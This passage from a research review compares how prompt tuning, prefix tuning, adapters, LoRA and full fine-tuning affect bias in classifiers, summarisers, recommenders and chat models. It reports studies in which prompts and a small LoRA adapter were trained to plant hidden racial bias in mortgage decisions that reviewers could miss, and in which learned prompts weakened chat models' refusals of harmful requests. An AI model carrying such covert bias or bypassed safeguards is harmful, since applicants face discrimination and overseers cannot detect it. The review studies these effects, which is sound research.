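| Numeracy, age | 8.8 (70.2%) | 8.1 (71.7%) | 10.0 (70.7%) | 3.4 (70.9%) |

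P-tuning was slightly fairer than full fine-tuning for hate speech and less fair in the other three comparisons. Dai and colleagues describe the first stage of their method as learning a prompt and fine-tuning the model, and they say that the P-tuning baseline learns the same model. The P-tuning results therefore seem to come from a fine-tuned model with a learned prompt, so they aren't good evidence about frozen models. The adapter results do come from a frozen model. The paper reports no variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

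The sentiment scores are large because Dai and colleagues built the dataset so that 70% of the happy tweets, but only 30% of the sad ones, were in African-American English. A classifier that ignored the content and called every tweet in that dialect happy would be right 70% of the time. The test tweets have the same imbalance, so relying on dialect improves accuracy. The three methods without debiasing become less fair as they become more accurate. CPAD loses some of the advantage of relying on dialect, which may explain why its accuracy fell by seven points.

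For hate speech, the bias score in every column equals one and a half times the difference in accuracy between the groups, so it doesn't separate harmless tweets labelled hateful from hateful tweets labelled harmless. A moderator can't use it to find out whether Black users have more harmless posts removed.

### Newer classifiers and decisions

Dong and colleagues found that a learned prompt can leave a frozen classifier more biased than full fine-tuning does, but their evidence comes from one small model of a kind developers now seldom choose for new products. With larger models, Ding and colleagues found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA and full fine-tuning. There is no obvious reason why learned prompts should affect fairness more predictably than LoRA does.

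*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an automatic search for prompts that would change a language model's mortgage approval decisions according to the race that applicants' names suggested. All four runs found prompts that substantially reduced approvals for applicants with Black-associated names on 500 held-out pairs of applications. None of the prompts explicitly encouraged racial bias, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning on 500 pairs of prompts was also very effective and cost less than a dollar in computing.

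This result fits the idea that a prompt can bring out a bias the model already has but doesn't normally show. We can infer little from it about how often this happens by accident, because the search rewarded the racial gap itself. A prompt trained to predict loan defaults would have a different objective and might widen the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

A useful experiment would measure one current model's error rates by group with a prompt written in words, with a learned prompt trained only for the task, and after full fine-tuning on the same data. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) makes part of this comparison for LoRA, testing a classifier trained only for the task against three versions that use different fairness methods. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained prefixes and prompts in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods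 for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, but they trained them to reduce bias.

### From labels to generated text

A classifier tuned to output "positive", "neutral" or "negative" can misjudge what people have written, but it can't describe a nurse as a woman, leave one group's opinions out of a summary or give a gay user worse advice. Equal error rates across groups therefore don't rule out stereotypes when the same frozen model generates text with a different prompt. Unequal error rates are some evidence that the model associates a group with something negative, but they don't show whether that association would affect the text it generates.

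Classifier bias can also distort measurements of bias in generated text. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) used a sentiment classifier to score what language models wrote about different groups. If a model wrote equally neutral passages about gay and straight people, but the classifier wrongly labeled 14% of the passages about gay people and 8% of those about straight people as negative, the model would appear to have a bias of six percentage points. That difference would come entirely from the classifier's errors. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this is a realistic risk for passages that mention homosexual people.

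The form of the request also affects measured bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) distinguishes prompts that set a model a task, such as recommending a job from a CV, from prompts that only let it continue a text. It finds measured gender bias to be brittle and calls for evaluations that don't look like evaluations to the model. A sentiment test built from templates looks very much like an evaluation. *Position* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) adds that the field has no formal framework for determining when bias test results will generalise to real users. For now, the only way to find out whether a learned prompt makes a model's writing more biased is to examine the writing.

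## Summaries written by prefix-tuned models

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on text written by prefix-tuned models. In a 2024 paper that introduced the second-order statistical parity difference, they tested how evenly nine models summarise left-leaning and right-leaning tweets, before and after tuning. Political stance is not a demographic attribute, so their results show whether a prefix can change whose views a model reports, but not how it affects the treatment of women or Muslims.

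### Nine models and four ways to tune them

The models were two sizes of BART, three of T5 and four of GPT-2, ranging from 60 million to 774 million parameters. All three families date from 2019 or 2020, and current models are far larger.

Huang and colleagues trained the models on 2,214 clusters of tweets about COVID-19 and politics, each with about 30 tweets on one subtopic posted on the same day. They tuned each model in four ways: full fine-tuning, adapters, prefix tuning with 200 positions, and training only the last layer of the decoder. They chose 200 positions so that the prefix would have about as many trainable parameters as the adapters. For each method, they picked the learning rate with the lowest validation loss, which is a fairer test of prefix tuning than using one rate for all four methods.

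The test inputs came from a different dataset, in which every tweet has a political label. Each input had 20 tweets. 100 inputs had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning tweets, 100 were three-quarters left-leaning, and 100 were three-quarters right-leaning. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) describes how hard it is, with naturally occurring documents, to separate the bias a summariser adds from the bias already in its source. Fixing the mix of tweets in advance solves this problem.

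### Counting the opinions in a summary

One sentence in a summary can contain opposing views, as in "Most users praise the tax plan, while the minority call it a gift to the rich." Huang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT split the summaries into single statements before classifying them. Their classifier was a version of RoBERTa further trained on tweets, which they fine-tuned on the labelled political tweets.

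The summaries in the training data follow a template that reports majority and minority opinions, so a statement containing "the minority" gets half the usual weight. If the classifier labels the praise as right-leaning and the criticism as left-leaning, the example has a left share of 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

The classifier has no neutral option, so it must label even "Users discuss the debate" as left or right. Its 91.6% accuracy is for tweets, but here it labels sentences that one model wrote and another rephrased. If tuning teaches a model the template, and the classifier tends to label that style as left-leaning, measured bias would rise after tuning even if the balance of opinions stayed the same.

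### Bias before and after tuning

The table shows the average absolute value of the published bias scores across the nine models. A score of 0.10 means that one side's share is 10 percentage points too high or too low.

| Tweets in the input | Untuned | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | 0.046 | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.134 | 0.144 |
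| Three-quarters left | 0.054 | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Three-quarters right | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.283 | 0.354 |

On balanced input, prefix tuning made all nine models more biased than they were without tuning. Each of the other methods increased bias in every model except T5 Base. Eight of the nine prefix-tuned models favoured the left, while BART Base slightly favoured the right.

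On balanced input, prefix tuning was less biased than full fine-tuning for five of the nine models and slightly less biased on average. With mostly left-leaning tweets, it was nearly twice as biased on average and the most biased of the four methods for six models. The small scores in that row are weak evidence, because the classifier's mistakes could give a perfectly fair summary a score of about 0.04.

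The untuned GPT-2 models also provide a less reliable baseline, because they barely summarised the tweets. Their ROUGE-1 scores, based on single-word overlap, were between 9 and 11, compared with 22 to 25 after full fine-tuning. Text that has little to do with the tweets can be evenly balanced by accident. The increases for BART and the two smaller T5 models are easier to trust, because those models had ROUGE-1 scores between 22 and 27 before tuning.

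### GPT-2 Large and T5 Large

The averages combine very different results for individual models. GPT-2 Large and T5 Large have almost the same number of parameters, but on balanced input, prefix tuning produced less bias than full fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large (0.067 versus 0.203) and more in T5 Large (0.492 versus 0.121).

To make the difference clearer, the next table converts the scores back into the percentage of each model's summary statements that the classifier labelled as left-leaning.

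| Model and method | Input 25% left | Input 50% left | Input 75% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 54% | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 60% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-2 Large, prefix tuning | 55% | 57% | 73% |
| T5 Large, untuned | 52% | 52% | 63% |
| T5 Large, full fine-tuning | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| T5 Large, prefix tuning | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Prefix-tuned T5 Large produced summaries that were 99% left-leaning whatever the tweets said. The model had learned something of the task, since tuning raised its ROUGE-1 score on ordinary test data from 15.1 to 26.4. The classifier makes enough mistakes that even a summary made up entirely of left-wing opinions should score about 92%, so 99% suggests that the model wrote sentences of a kind the classifier almost always labels left. The scores can't show whether the model was strongly partisan or wrote much the same thing for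 every input.

The good result for GPT-2 Large is also doubtful. Prefix tuning raised its ROUGE-1 score only from 10.8 to 12.5, while full fine-tuning raised it to 24.6. The prefix may have added little bias because it changed the model's summaries so little.

### Fewer parameters and less bias

Huang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that tuning fewer parameters produces less bias than standard fine-tuning. On balanced input, last-layer tuning was less biased for all nine models and adapters were for eight, though a few of the differences are tiny. The prefix-tuning results support the conclusion much less well, because prefix tuning was fairer than full fine-tuning for both BART models and three of the four GPT-2 models, but less fair for all three T5 models. The number of parameters can't explain why prefix tuning was more biased than adapters on average, because the researchers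 had made the numbers similar.

Prefix tuning also produced worse summaries than full fine-tuning for every model except T5 Small. Its average ROUGE-1 score was 20.7, compared with 27.2 for full fine-tuning and 26.2 for adapters. The smaller standard GPT-2 and T5 Base scored slightly lower with a prefix than with no tuning.

Prefix tuning looks best on BART Base, where it produced a bias of 0.050 and a ROUGE-1 score of 29.4, compared with 0.258 and 32.0 for full fine-tuning. But adapters produced almost the same bias as prefix tuning (0.053) and almost the same ROUGE-1 score as full fine-tuning (31.9), so a developer who wanted balanced summaries from this model would have had little reason to choose prefix tuning.

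Huang and colleagues then trained the models again on one topic at a time. Average bias on balanced input was:

| Training data | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Both topics | 0.194 | 0.214 |
| COVID-19 only | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| Elections only | 0.168 | 0.128 |

Prefix tuning was now more biased than full fine-tuning for seven of the nine models after training on COVID-19 and for six after training on elections. Huang and colleagues infer that narrow training data can harm fairness when few parameters are tuned. The averages don't really show this for prefix tuning, whose bias hardly changed. It lost its advantage mostly because full fine-tuning became fairer. Each single-topic dataset was also smaller than the combined one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a narrow topic from that of having fewer examples.

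Individual prefix-tuned models changed much more than the average did. The bias of BART Base rose from 0.050 to 0.236 after training on COVID-19 alone, while that of T5 Large fell from 0.492 to 0.126. In each case only the prefix was different, because the model's weights were frozen.

Huang and colleagues think that the pattern of bias in the tuned models mainly reflects the bias of the pretrained models. The direction of the bias is consistent with this, since most models leaned left both before and after tuning, but its size is not. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between bias before tuning and bias after prefix tuning is only 0.27 on balanced input, whereas simple inheritance would make it close to 1. This looks more like prefixes selecting different behaviours from the same model. However, the paper reports no variation between training runs, so T5 Large might have scored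 quite differently with another random seed.

### Nationality errors

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying demographic bias in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, but they did not include prefix tuning. They replaced the names in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with names from other countries. In one biography, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to "Naoki Tsukahara" and left the rest alone, including the statement that the athlete is from France. In BART's summary, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo.

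A summary counted as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table shows how often BART made this error after being tuned on a dataset of news summaries, broken down by the origin of the new name.

| Method | American | European | Asian | African | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
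| Adapters | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Last layer | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The pattern persisted when Ladhak and colleagues used names from outside Wikipedia, so memorised biographies don't explain it. The error rates were 4% for German names and 2% for French ones, but 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones.

The errors seem to come largely from pretraining. Before tuning BART for summaries, Ladhak and colleagues had it complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of ___". It filled in the expected country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of American ones. Across nationalities, the correlation between this accuracy and the error rate after tuning was about 0.8. The correlation was above 0.9 when they tuned BART on two cleaner news datasets, though the errors became much rarer.

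Ladhak and colleagues conclude that tuning fewer parameters reduces the number of errors but leaves their distribution across nationalities essentially unchanged. Whether the distribution changes depends on how one compares the groups. With adapters, the gap in error rates between Asian and American names shrank from 24 percentage points to 11, and the ratio fell from about 10 to 6. With last-layer tuning, the gap shrank just as much, but the ratio rose to 16. The last-layer model also copied longer stretches of the article, which makes it easier to avoid inventing a nationality.

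The errors are strongly linked to pretraining, so BART would probably still make most of them on Asian names after prefix tuning. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because adapters and prefixes of similar size often had very different effects on the same model in the tweet experiments. *AdvSumm* (2025) later tried to remove the errors with adversarial training, which made them much rarer for Asian names but slightly more common for a few pairs of countries.

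### Newer summarisers

In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) studied pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights so that it takes less computation to run. They applied the same measure of political balance, along with three others, to three newer models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and TinyLlama. Fairness generally fell as they deleted more weights, sometimes even when the quality of the summaries held up. A developer who checks only ROUGE scores could therefore miss a loss of balance, whether it comes from pruning or from a prefix.

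In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on news stories, using only worded prompts. Each story combined articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The models gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest. A classifier that recognises only left and right, like the one in the tweet experiments, could not have detected that centrist views were underrepresented.

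### Recommendations

Recommendation systems built on language models also generate text, as item names or numbers. In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained prefixes for P5, a recommendation model with about 110 million parameters that identifies users and films by number. Although P5's training data did not explicitly include users' personal attributes, a classifier could predict a user's gender from the model's internal vectors with a score of 75%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

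Hua and colleagues trained a prefix to recommend well and to make this classifier fail. The prefix lowered the classifier's score for gender to 54%, but it also reduced how often the model's first choice from 101 films was correct, from 30.3% to 26.8%. Longer prefixes generally improved the recommendations but hid the attributes less well. One explanation is that a longer prefix lets the model use more of the information that predicts a user's taste, including clues to gender. A prefix trained only to recommend would test this, but the study did not include one.

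Hiding gender from a classifier also doesn't guarantee that men and women get the same recommendations. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six open models pairs of prompts that differed only in a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". The difference between a model's internal vectors for the two prompts was only weakly related to the difference between the ten items it recommended for each. When they suppressed the internal signal for gender in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference between the vectors became almost eight times smaller, but the difference between the film lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists.

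Lu and colleagues also ran a small test with a prompt written in ordinary words. They used a search program to optimise the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding it only for film recommendations that matched users' favourite genres, not for fairness. The optimised prompt modestly changed the measured difference between the lists for men and women, compared with two handwritten prompts, but did not remove it. The test covered only one model, one attribute and one kind of product.

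The paper also lists reductions of about 5% from optimised prompts in six conditions. Three of these figures are estimates that assume a 5% drop. The three labelled as measurements are also almost exactly 5%, so the list is weak evidence that optimising a prompt for usefulness makes recommendations fairer.

There seems to be no similar test of prefix tuning for dialogue. The closest evidence comes from the chat models that Taraghi and colleagues tuned.

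## Chat models adapted with prompt tuning and P-tuning

The main evidence on chat models comes from a study by Taraghi and colleagues, published in November 2025 and since revised. They tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations, with no fairness term in the objective, and compared each tuned model's answers to BBQ questions with the original model's answers. Learned prompts made the models less accurate, but it is much less clear whether they also made the wrong answers more stereotyped.

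### Four models, four methods and six settings

The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all from 2024. Meta filtered unsafe material out of Llama's pretraining data, then trained the model in two stages to refuse unsafe requests. Alibaba considered debiasing, truthfulness and safety when choosing Qwen's fine-tuning data. Google considered safety when choosing Gemma's data but describes no separate safety training. Mistral AI states that its model has no moderation mechanism.

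Taraghi and colleagues tuned each model with LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning. They left out prefix tuning for software reasons, so the results don't cover prompts that act in every layer.

The training data came from two datasets that are popular on Hugging Face. UltraChat contains conversations written by ChatGPT, and UltraFeedback contains requests with several answers each, which GPT-4 has scored. The researchers drew about 20,800 examples from each. They used two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing a given answer, as in the objective described earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and rewards it for making the better one relatively more probable. The six settings were:

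| Training | Dataset | Learning rate | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraChat | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |

DPO did not work with Gemma, so each method had 22 combinations of model and setting. Four methods with three repeats gave 264 tuned models.

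Taraghi and colleagues removed 29 models before scoring fairness. Of these, 10 produced invalid probabilities and 19 gave replies to 100 conversation prompts that GPT-4o graded below 4 out of 10.

At least 17 of those 19 used learned prompts. Thirteen were prompt-tuned versions of Llama and four were P-tuned versions of Gemma. Two more prompt-tuned versions of Llama were among the ten that produced invalid probabilities. The experiment included only 18 such versions of Llama, so at most three remained. The fairness results for prompt-tuned Llama therefore describe only those unusually successful runs.

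### Accuracy and bias by method and model

The untuned models answered 80% to 90% of the disambiguated questions correctly, with bias scores between 0.05 and 0.08. They differed much more on the ambiguous questions, where Qwen did far better than the others and Gemma did worst.

After tuning, accuracy fell on both kinds of question, more clearly on ambiguous ones, where a quarter of the combinations lost 13 percentage points or more. The next table gives standardised effect sizes for the change from the untuned model. On the scale Taraghi and colleagues use, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

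| Tuned models | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.39 | – | 0.26 |
| LoRA | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| IA3 | – | – | – | – |
| Prompt tuning | 0.63 | 0.82 | – | – |
| P-tuning | 0.86 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Llama | 0.49 | 0.48 | – | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 | – |
| Qwen | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.75 | – |

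Prompt tuning and P-tuning lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, LoRA lowered it only on ambiguous ones, and IA3 had no significant effect. No method significantly changed either bias score.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Taraghi and colleagues wrote that prompt-based methods lowered accuracy and increased bias. The revised abstract drops the claim about bias and mentions only worse "fairness accuracy", which fits the tests better. Anyone who cites this study as proof that prompt tuning increases bias is probably relying on the older abstract.

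The revised abstract still describes both LoRA and IA3 as less disruptive to fairness than learned prompts. IA3 provides most of the support for this, since it preserved accuracy on ambiguous questions significantly better than each of the other three methods. LoRA did not differ significantly from prompt tuning or P-tuning on any of the four overall fairness measures. It may still be somewhat better, since it did not lose accuracy on disambiguated questions, but the direct comparison doesn't establish that.

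The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method, so a developer can't assume that a method's average effect will appear in a particular model. Llama lost significantly more ambiguous accuracy than Qwen or Gemma, while Qwen had no significant overall change on any measure. The first version listed prompt-tuned Qwen among the combinations that did comparatively well on at least three of the four measures.

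Taraghi and colleagues conclude that training settings matter less than method or model. DPO may be an exception, since it caused no significant change on any of the four measures and preserved ambiguous accuracy better than supervised training. The effect size for that difference was 0.81, which is within the range for the differences between IA3 and the other methods on the same measure (0.66 to 0.90). The DPO comparison covers only three models, because Gemma had no DPO runs.

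### More wrong answers, but not clearly more stereotyped ones

The bias score for ambiguous questions is the error rate times the lean, so a model that makes more errors but keeps the same score must have a lower lean. Untuned Llama's lean is 0.37. If tuning lowered its accuracy from 0.57 to 0.44 and left the score at 0.16, the lean would fall to 0.16/0.56, or 0.29. The model would name a person without evidence more often, but those guesses would follow stereotypes less closely.

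With learned prompts, accuracy fell and the bias score did not change significantly, which is roughly what we would expect if the models answered more at random. Gemma is a clearer case. Averaged over all methods, its accuracy and its bias score on ambiguous questions both fell, which is possible only if its wrong answers became less stereotyped. The researchers' pattern matching could produce a similar effect if it misclassified replies.

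It would be wrong to call the tuned models just as fair, because a model asked which of two people committed a crime, with no evidence, should not name either one, even at random. But a developer would deal with random guessing differently from a stronger stereotype, and the study provides much better evidence of random guessing.

The bias figures also ignore direction, because Taraghi and colleagues compare absolute values, so a model that goes from 0.05 to −0.05 counts as unchanged. For single attributes, they found 31 cases in which the sign flipped: 15 after P-tuning, eight after LoRA, five after prompt tuning and three after IA3. Eighteen of the 31 concerned sexual orientation. Most of these scores were close to zero to begin with, so the flips are weak evidence of a real reversal, but they suggest that P-tuning caused the most erratic changes.

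### Results for nine attributes

BBQ-Lite covers age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status and sexual orientation. For each method, the table shows how many of these nine attributes had results that differed significantly from those of the untuned models.

| Method | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
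|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| IA3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt tuning | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| P-tuning | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The accuracy columns contain 44 significant changes out of a possible 72, and the bias columns contain 11. At the 5% level, about four of 72 tests would look significant by chance.

Race is the main exception to the weak results on bias. On disambiguated questions about race, both kinds of learned prompt changed the bias score significantly and had worse averages than LoRA and IA3. The pattern for physical appearance is similar but less complete. IA3 did better than both learned prompts, and LoRA did better than prompt tuning. Because the text of disambiguated questions contains the right answer, a higher score means the model makes more errors that fit the stereotype or fewer that go against it. The results for these two attributes are the study's best evidence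 that learned prompts can increase bias as well as errors.

The pattern was reversed for age, where prompt tuning gave better bias scores on ambiguous questions than either LoRA or IA3. Its largest effect on accuracy was also on age questions, in their disambiguated form, with an effect size of 1.05. A model with worse reading comprehension will often show less bias, so the better bias scores are probably not a worthwhile improvement.

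Accuracy fell furthest for sexual orientation and nationality. Both, like race, were among the attributes on which the untuned models had been fairest, so a good score before tuning doesn't guarantee a good one afterwards. An overall average can hide such losses, even when the training is meant to improve fairness. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models to be fairer about gender, which raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions by 2.8% to 3.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B became significantly less accurate on questions about disability.

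### Whether learned prompts bypass safeguards

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapter-based methods leave a chat model's safeguards mostly intact, while a learned prompt changes how the model represents the input and can bypass those safeguards. On 330 harmful requests, both kinds of learned prompt made the models significantly less safe, while IA3 made them significantly safer. This fits the explanation, because a prompt that only made a model worse at answering would not obviously make it more likely to help with fraud.

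Bypassed safeguards don't explain the fairness results as well. Mistral came without safety training, so it had the fewest safeguards to lose, yet it had the largest effect size for lost accuracy on ambiguous questions. Qwen, whose maker had paid explicit attention to bias, changed least. If bypassed safeguards were the main problem, we would expect something closer to the opposite, although these figures pool all four methods and Qwen's training may have been more robust.

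The losses on disambiguated questions are also hard to explain this way. When a text says that the boy is afraid of failing math, a model only needs to read the sentence to name the boy, and needs no safeguard to do so. Both kinds of learned prompt made the models worse at answering such questions.

Adapters can also disturb safeguards. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reports that a LoRA adapter deliberately trained to produce bias made a chat model's mortgage decisions consistently biased, with fewer than 6,000 trainable parameters in a single layer. The evidence on LoRA in ordinary use is mixed. Ding and colleagues found no consistent harm to fairness compared with full fine-tuning, but *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that LoRA with small matrices widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups.

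A learned prompt doesn't always change a model more than an adapter does. *PRIDE* (2025) trained soft prompts and LoRA adapters on the same corpus of 3.1 million news sentences to reduce bias against LGBTQIA+ people. The soft prompts, which had ten vectors, barely changed the bias scores, while LoRA lowered them for nearly every identity. This task was different from tuning on conversations, so the finding doesn't contradict the results of Taraghi and colleagues.

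Bailey and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space away from those of natural language. This is compatible with the safeguard explanation, because safety training uses ordinary text and might not carry over to such unfamiliar input. It doesn't confirm the explanation, since unfamiliar input might equally make a model worse at everything.

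### Whether the prompts were badly tuned

The alternative explanation is that the prompts damaged question answering in general, and that fairness accuracy fell along with it. The most direct evidence is that nearly all of the discarded models, which could no longer hold a conversation after tuning, had learned prompts. Among the remaining models, those with learned prompts still had significantly lower conversation grades than those with IA3. Across the study, conversation grades and BBQ accuracy tended to rise and fall together, while bias on ambiguous questions was unrelated to either.

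The result also agrees with the tests by Belanec and colleagues, in which prompt tuning and P-tuning lowered the same Llama model's average score on tasks unrelated to fairness.

The training settings could well be the cause. Taraghi and colleagues used the same learning rates for every method, mostly 0.00002 and sometimes 0.001. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3 for prompt tuning. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (2023) tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and got the best results with 0.1, which is 5,000 times Taraghi and colleagues' lower rate. Training every method for the same number of passes through the data also puts prompts at a disadvantage, because they converge much more slowly than other parameter-efficient methods, as *LLM as a Complementary Optimizer to Gradient Descent* (2024) points out.

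Slow training is a bigger problem for prompts than for adapters because of where each starts. LoRA and IA3 start from settings that don't change the model's behaviour, so a badly undertrained adapter leaves the model roughly as it was. Taraghi and colleagues started their soft prompts from random numbers, so an undertrained prompt puts 20 nearly random vectors in front of every question the original model receives. *Prompt tuning*, the Hugging Face documentation for this method, warns that such vectors may fall outside the region that real embeddings occupy.

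By a rough calculation, the vectors may have moved very little. Common optimisers such as AdamW change each number by at most about the learning rate in one step. With eight examples per batch, one pass through 20,800 examples takes 2,600 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.00002 no number moves by much more than 0.05. Five passes allow about 0.26. If the starting values were spread between −0.5 and 0.5, as in one of Lester and colleagues' set-ups, a prompt trained for one pass would still consist mostly of its random starting values.

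If so, IA3 may have protected fairness because it hardly changed the model. That is useful to a developer only if the model also learned the task, and finding out would require comparing the methods at equal task performance.

Badly tuned prompts can't explain all of the results. LoRA didn't have that problem and lost hardly any accuracy on disambiguated questions, yet its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell for all nine attributes. This may be because the training conversations favor full, helpful answers, so any method that learns from them could make a model less likely to answer "unknown". Learned prompts would then make a model both less cautious and worse at reading, while LoRA would only make it less cautious.

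Pooled over all methods, the lower learning rate preserved ambiguous accuracy better than the higher one. This result can't show whether the rates were too low for prompts, because 0.001 is high for some methods but still very low for prompt tuning. A direct test would start the prompts from an ordinary instruction, choose a learning rate for each method separately, and include the untuned model with an untrained random prompt as a control. If that control lost as much accuracy as the prompt-tuned models, training would not be the cause of the loss.

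### Longer prompts

For the revised paper, Taraghi and colleagues trained 84 more models to check whether their conclusions depended on details of each method. They tried prompts of 50 and 100 vectors in addition to the original 20, larger LoRA matrices, and a different placement for IA3. All these runs used supervised training on UltraFeedback with five passes and a learning rate of 0.00002.

Prompt tuning lowered average accuracy on both kinds of BBQ question at all three prompt lengths. P-tuning with longer prompts still lowered accuracy, and it increased the size of the bias score on disambiguated questions. IA3 was less robust than it had seemed, because in its new placement it lowered average accuracy on ambiguous questions and slightly increased both bias scores.

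Only two of 15 tests for differences among prompt lengths or LoRA sizes were significant, and follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two settings. These comparisons had little chance of finding one because each has only four pairs of values, one for each base model. Even if all four change in the same direction, a two-sided test of this kind gives a *p*-value of 2/2⁴, or 0.125. So the data can't show that prompt length is unimportant, but they make it unlikely that 20 vectors were too few. This agrees with the text-entry study, where ten vectors worked best and longer prompts made training less stable.

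These runs do not resolve the main doubt, because they kept the low learning rate. The revised paper also acknowledges that other starting values might change its results.

### Training on code

The revised paper also includes 96 models tuned on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions with model-written answers. Taraghi and colleagues tuned the same four models with the same four methods, using only supervised training and the lower learning rate, for one or five passes over the data.

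Accuracy on ambiguous questions was significantly lower overall than in the untuned models (effect size 0.67), and the change was significant for each of the nine attributes. Bias on disambiguated questions also changed significantly overall (effect size 0.44), most clearly for disability and race. Accuracy on disambiguated questions and bias on ambiguous ones did not change significantly overall.

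Programming exercises contain very little about women, Muslims or old people, so the models probably did not learn stereotypes from this data. The loss of accuracy on ambiguous questions looks more like a general side effect of further training. It fits the idea that training on programming exercises, which nearly always have an answer, makes models less likely to answer "unknown".

Taraghi and colleagues compared each of these models with one trained in the same way on UltraFeedback. The only overall difference in fairness they found was that the models trained on code were more accurate on disambiguated questions. For questions about disability, the models trained on code were also more accurate on disambiguated questions, but they had higher bias scores on both ambiguous and disambiguated ones.

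The overall tests combine all four methods, so they show that tuning on code can affect fairness, but not that prompt tuning or P-tuning harms fairness more than LoRA does. The researchers removed models that had stopped working properly after tuning on conversation data, but not after tuning on code, so some of the losses may come from models that no one would use.

### Newer models

No one seems to have independently replicated this comparison or run an equivalent one on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use soft prompts with newer models, though. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained them for Qwen 3.5 9B and the smaller, older Llama 3.2 1B, to make the models judge texts more like human annotators. The prompts improved the judgements, and training was more stable with the larger model. The study did not test fairness,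 but it suggests that well-tuned prompts don't necessarily do the kind of damage that prompt tuning did to Llama 3.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make newer models behave badly. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models then applied the same behaviour where it was inappropriate. On tests of gender equality, Qwen and Llama models failed 0.6% to 3.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards. This effect is far larger than any in the ordinary conversation data, probably because the researchers chose examples that would be harmful if a model generalised them too widely. A company that tunes a prompt on its own customer conversations could include such examples without knowing it. It is not yet known whether a learned prompt would spread the behaviour as readily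 as other fine-tuning.

### Audits of systems in use

Companies can buy prompt tuning as a service. IBM's *Prompt tuning* describes a tool that adjusts a prompt vector over many passes through a customer's examples to find the one that works best. Customers can initialize the vector from their own text or from random values, and IBM notes that starting from text can give a good result sooner. The fairness results are a second reason to prefer text, although no one has tested whether it makes the outputs fairer.

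None of the studies discussed so far audits a product known to run on a learned prompt. Published audits usually examine general chat models. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, sent GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B pairs of requests that differed in the user's identity, through the same kind of interface developers use. Companies that sell prompt-tuned systems may have done similar tests and kept the results private.

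An outside auditor could use this design on a prompt-tuned product and might well find a gap between groups. But a learned prompt is stored on the provider's servers, and a user can't see it or switch it off. To find out whether the prompt caused the gap, someone has to ask the model the same questions without the prompt, and usually only the provider can do that.

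## Whether bias carries over when the prompt is made of words

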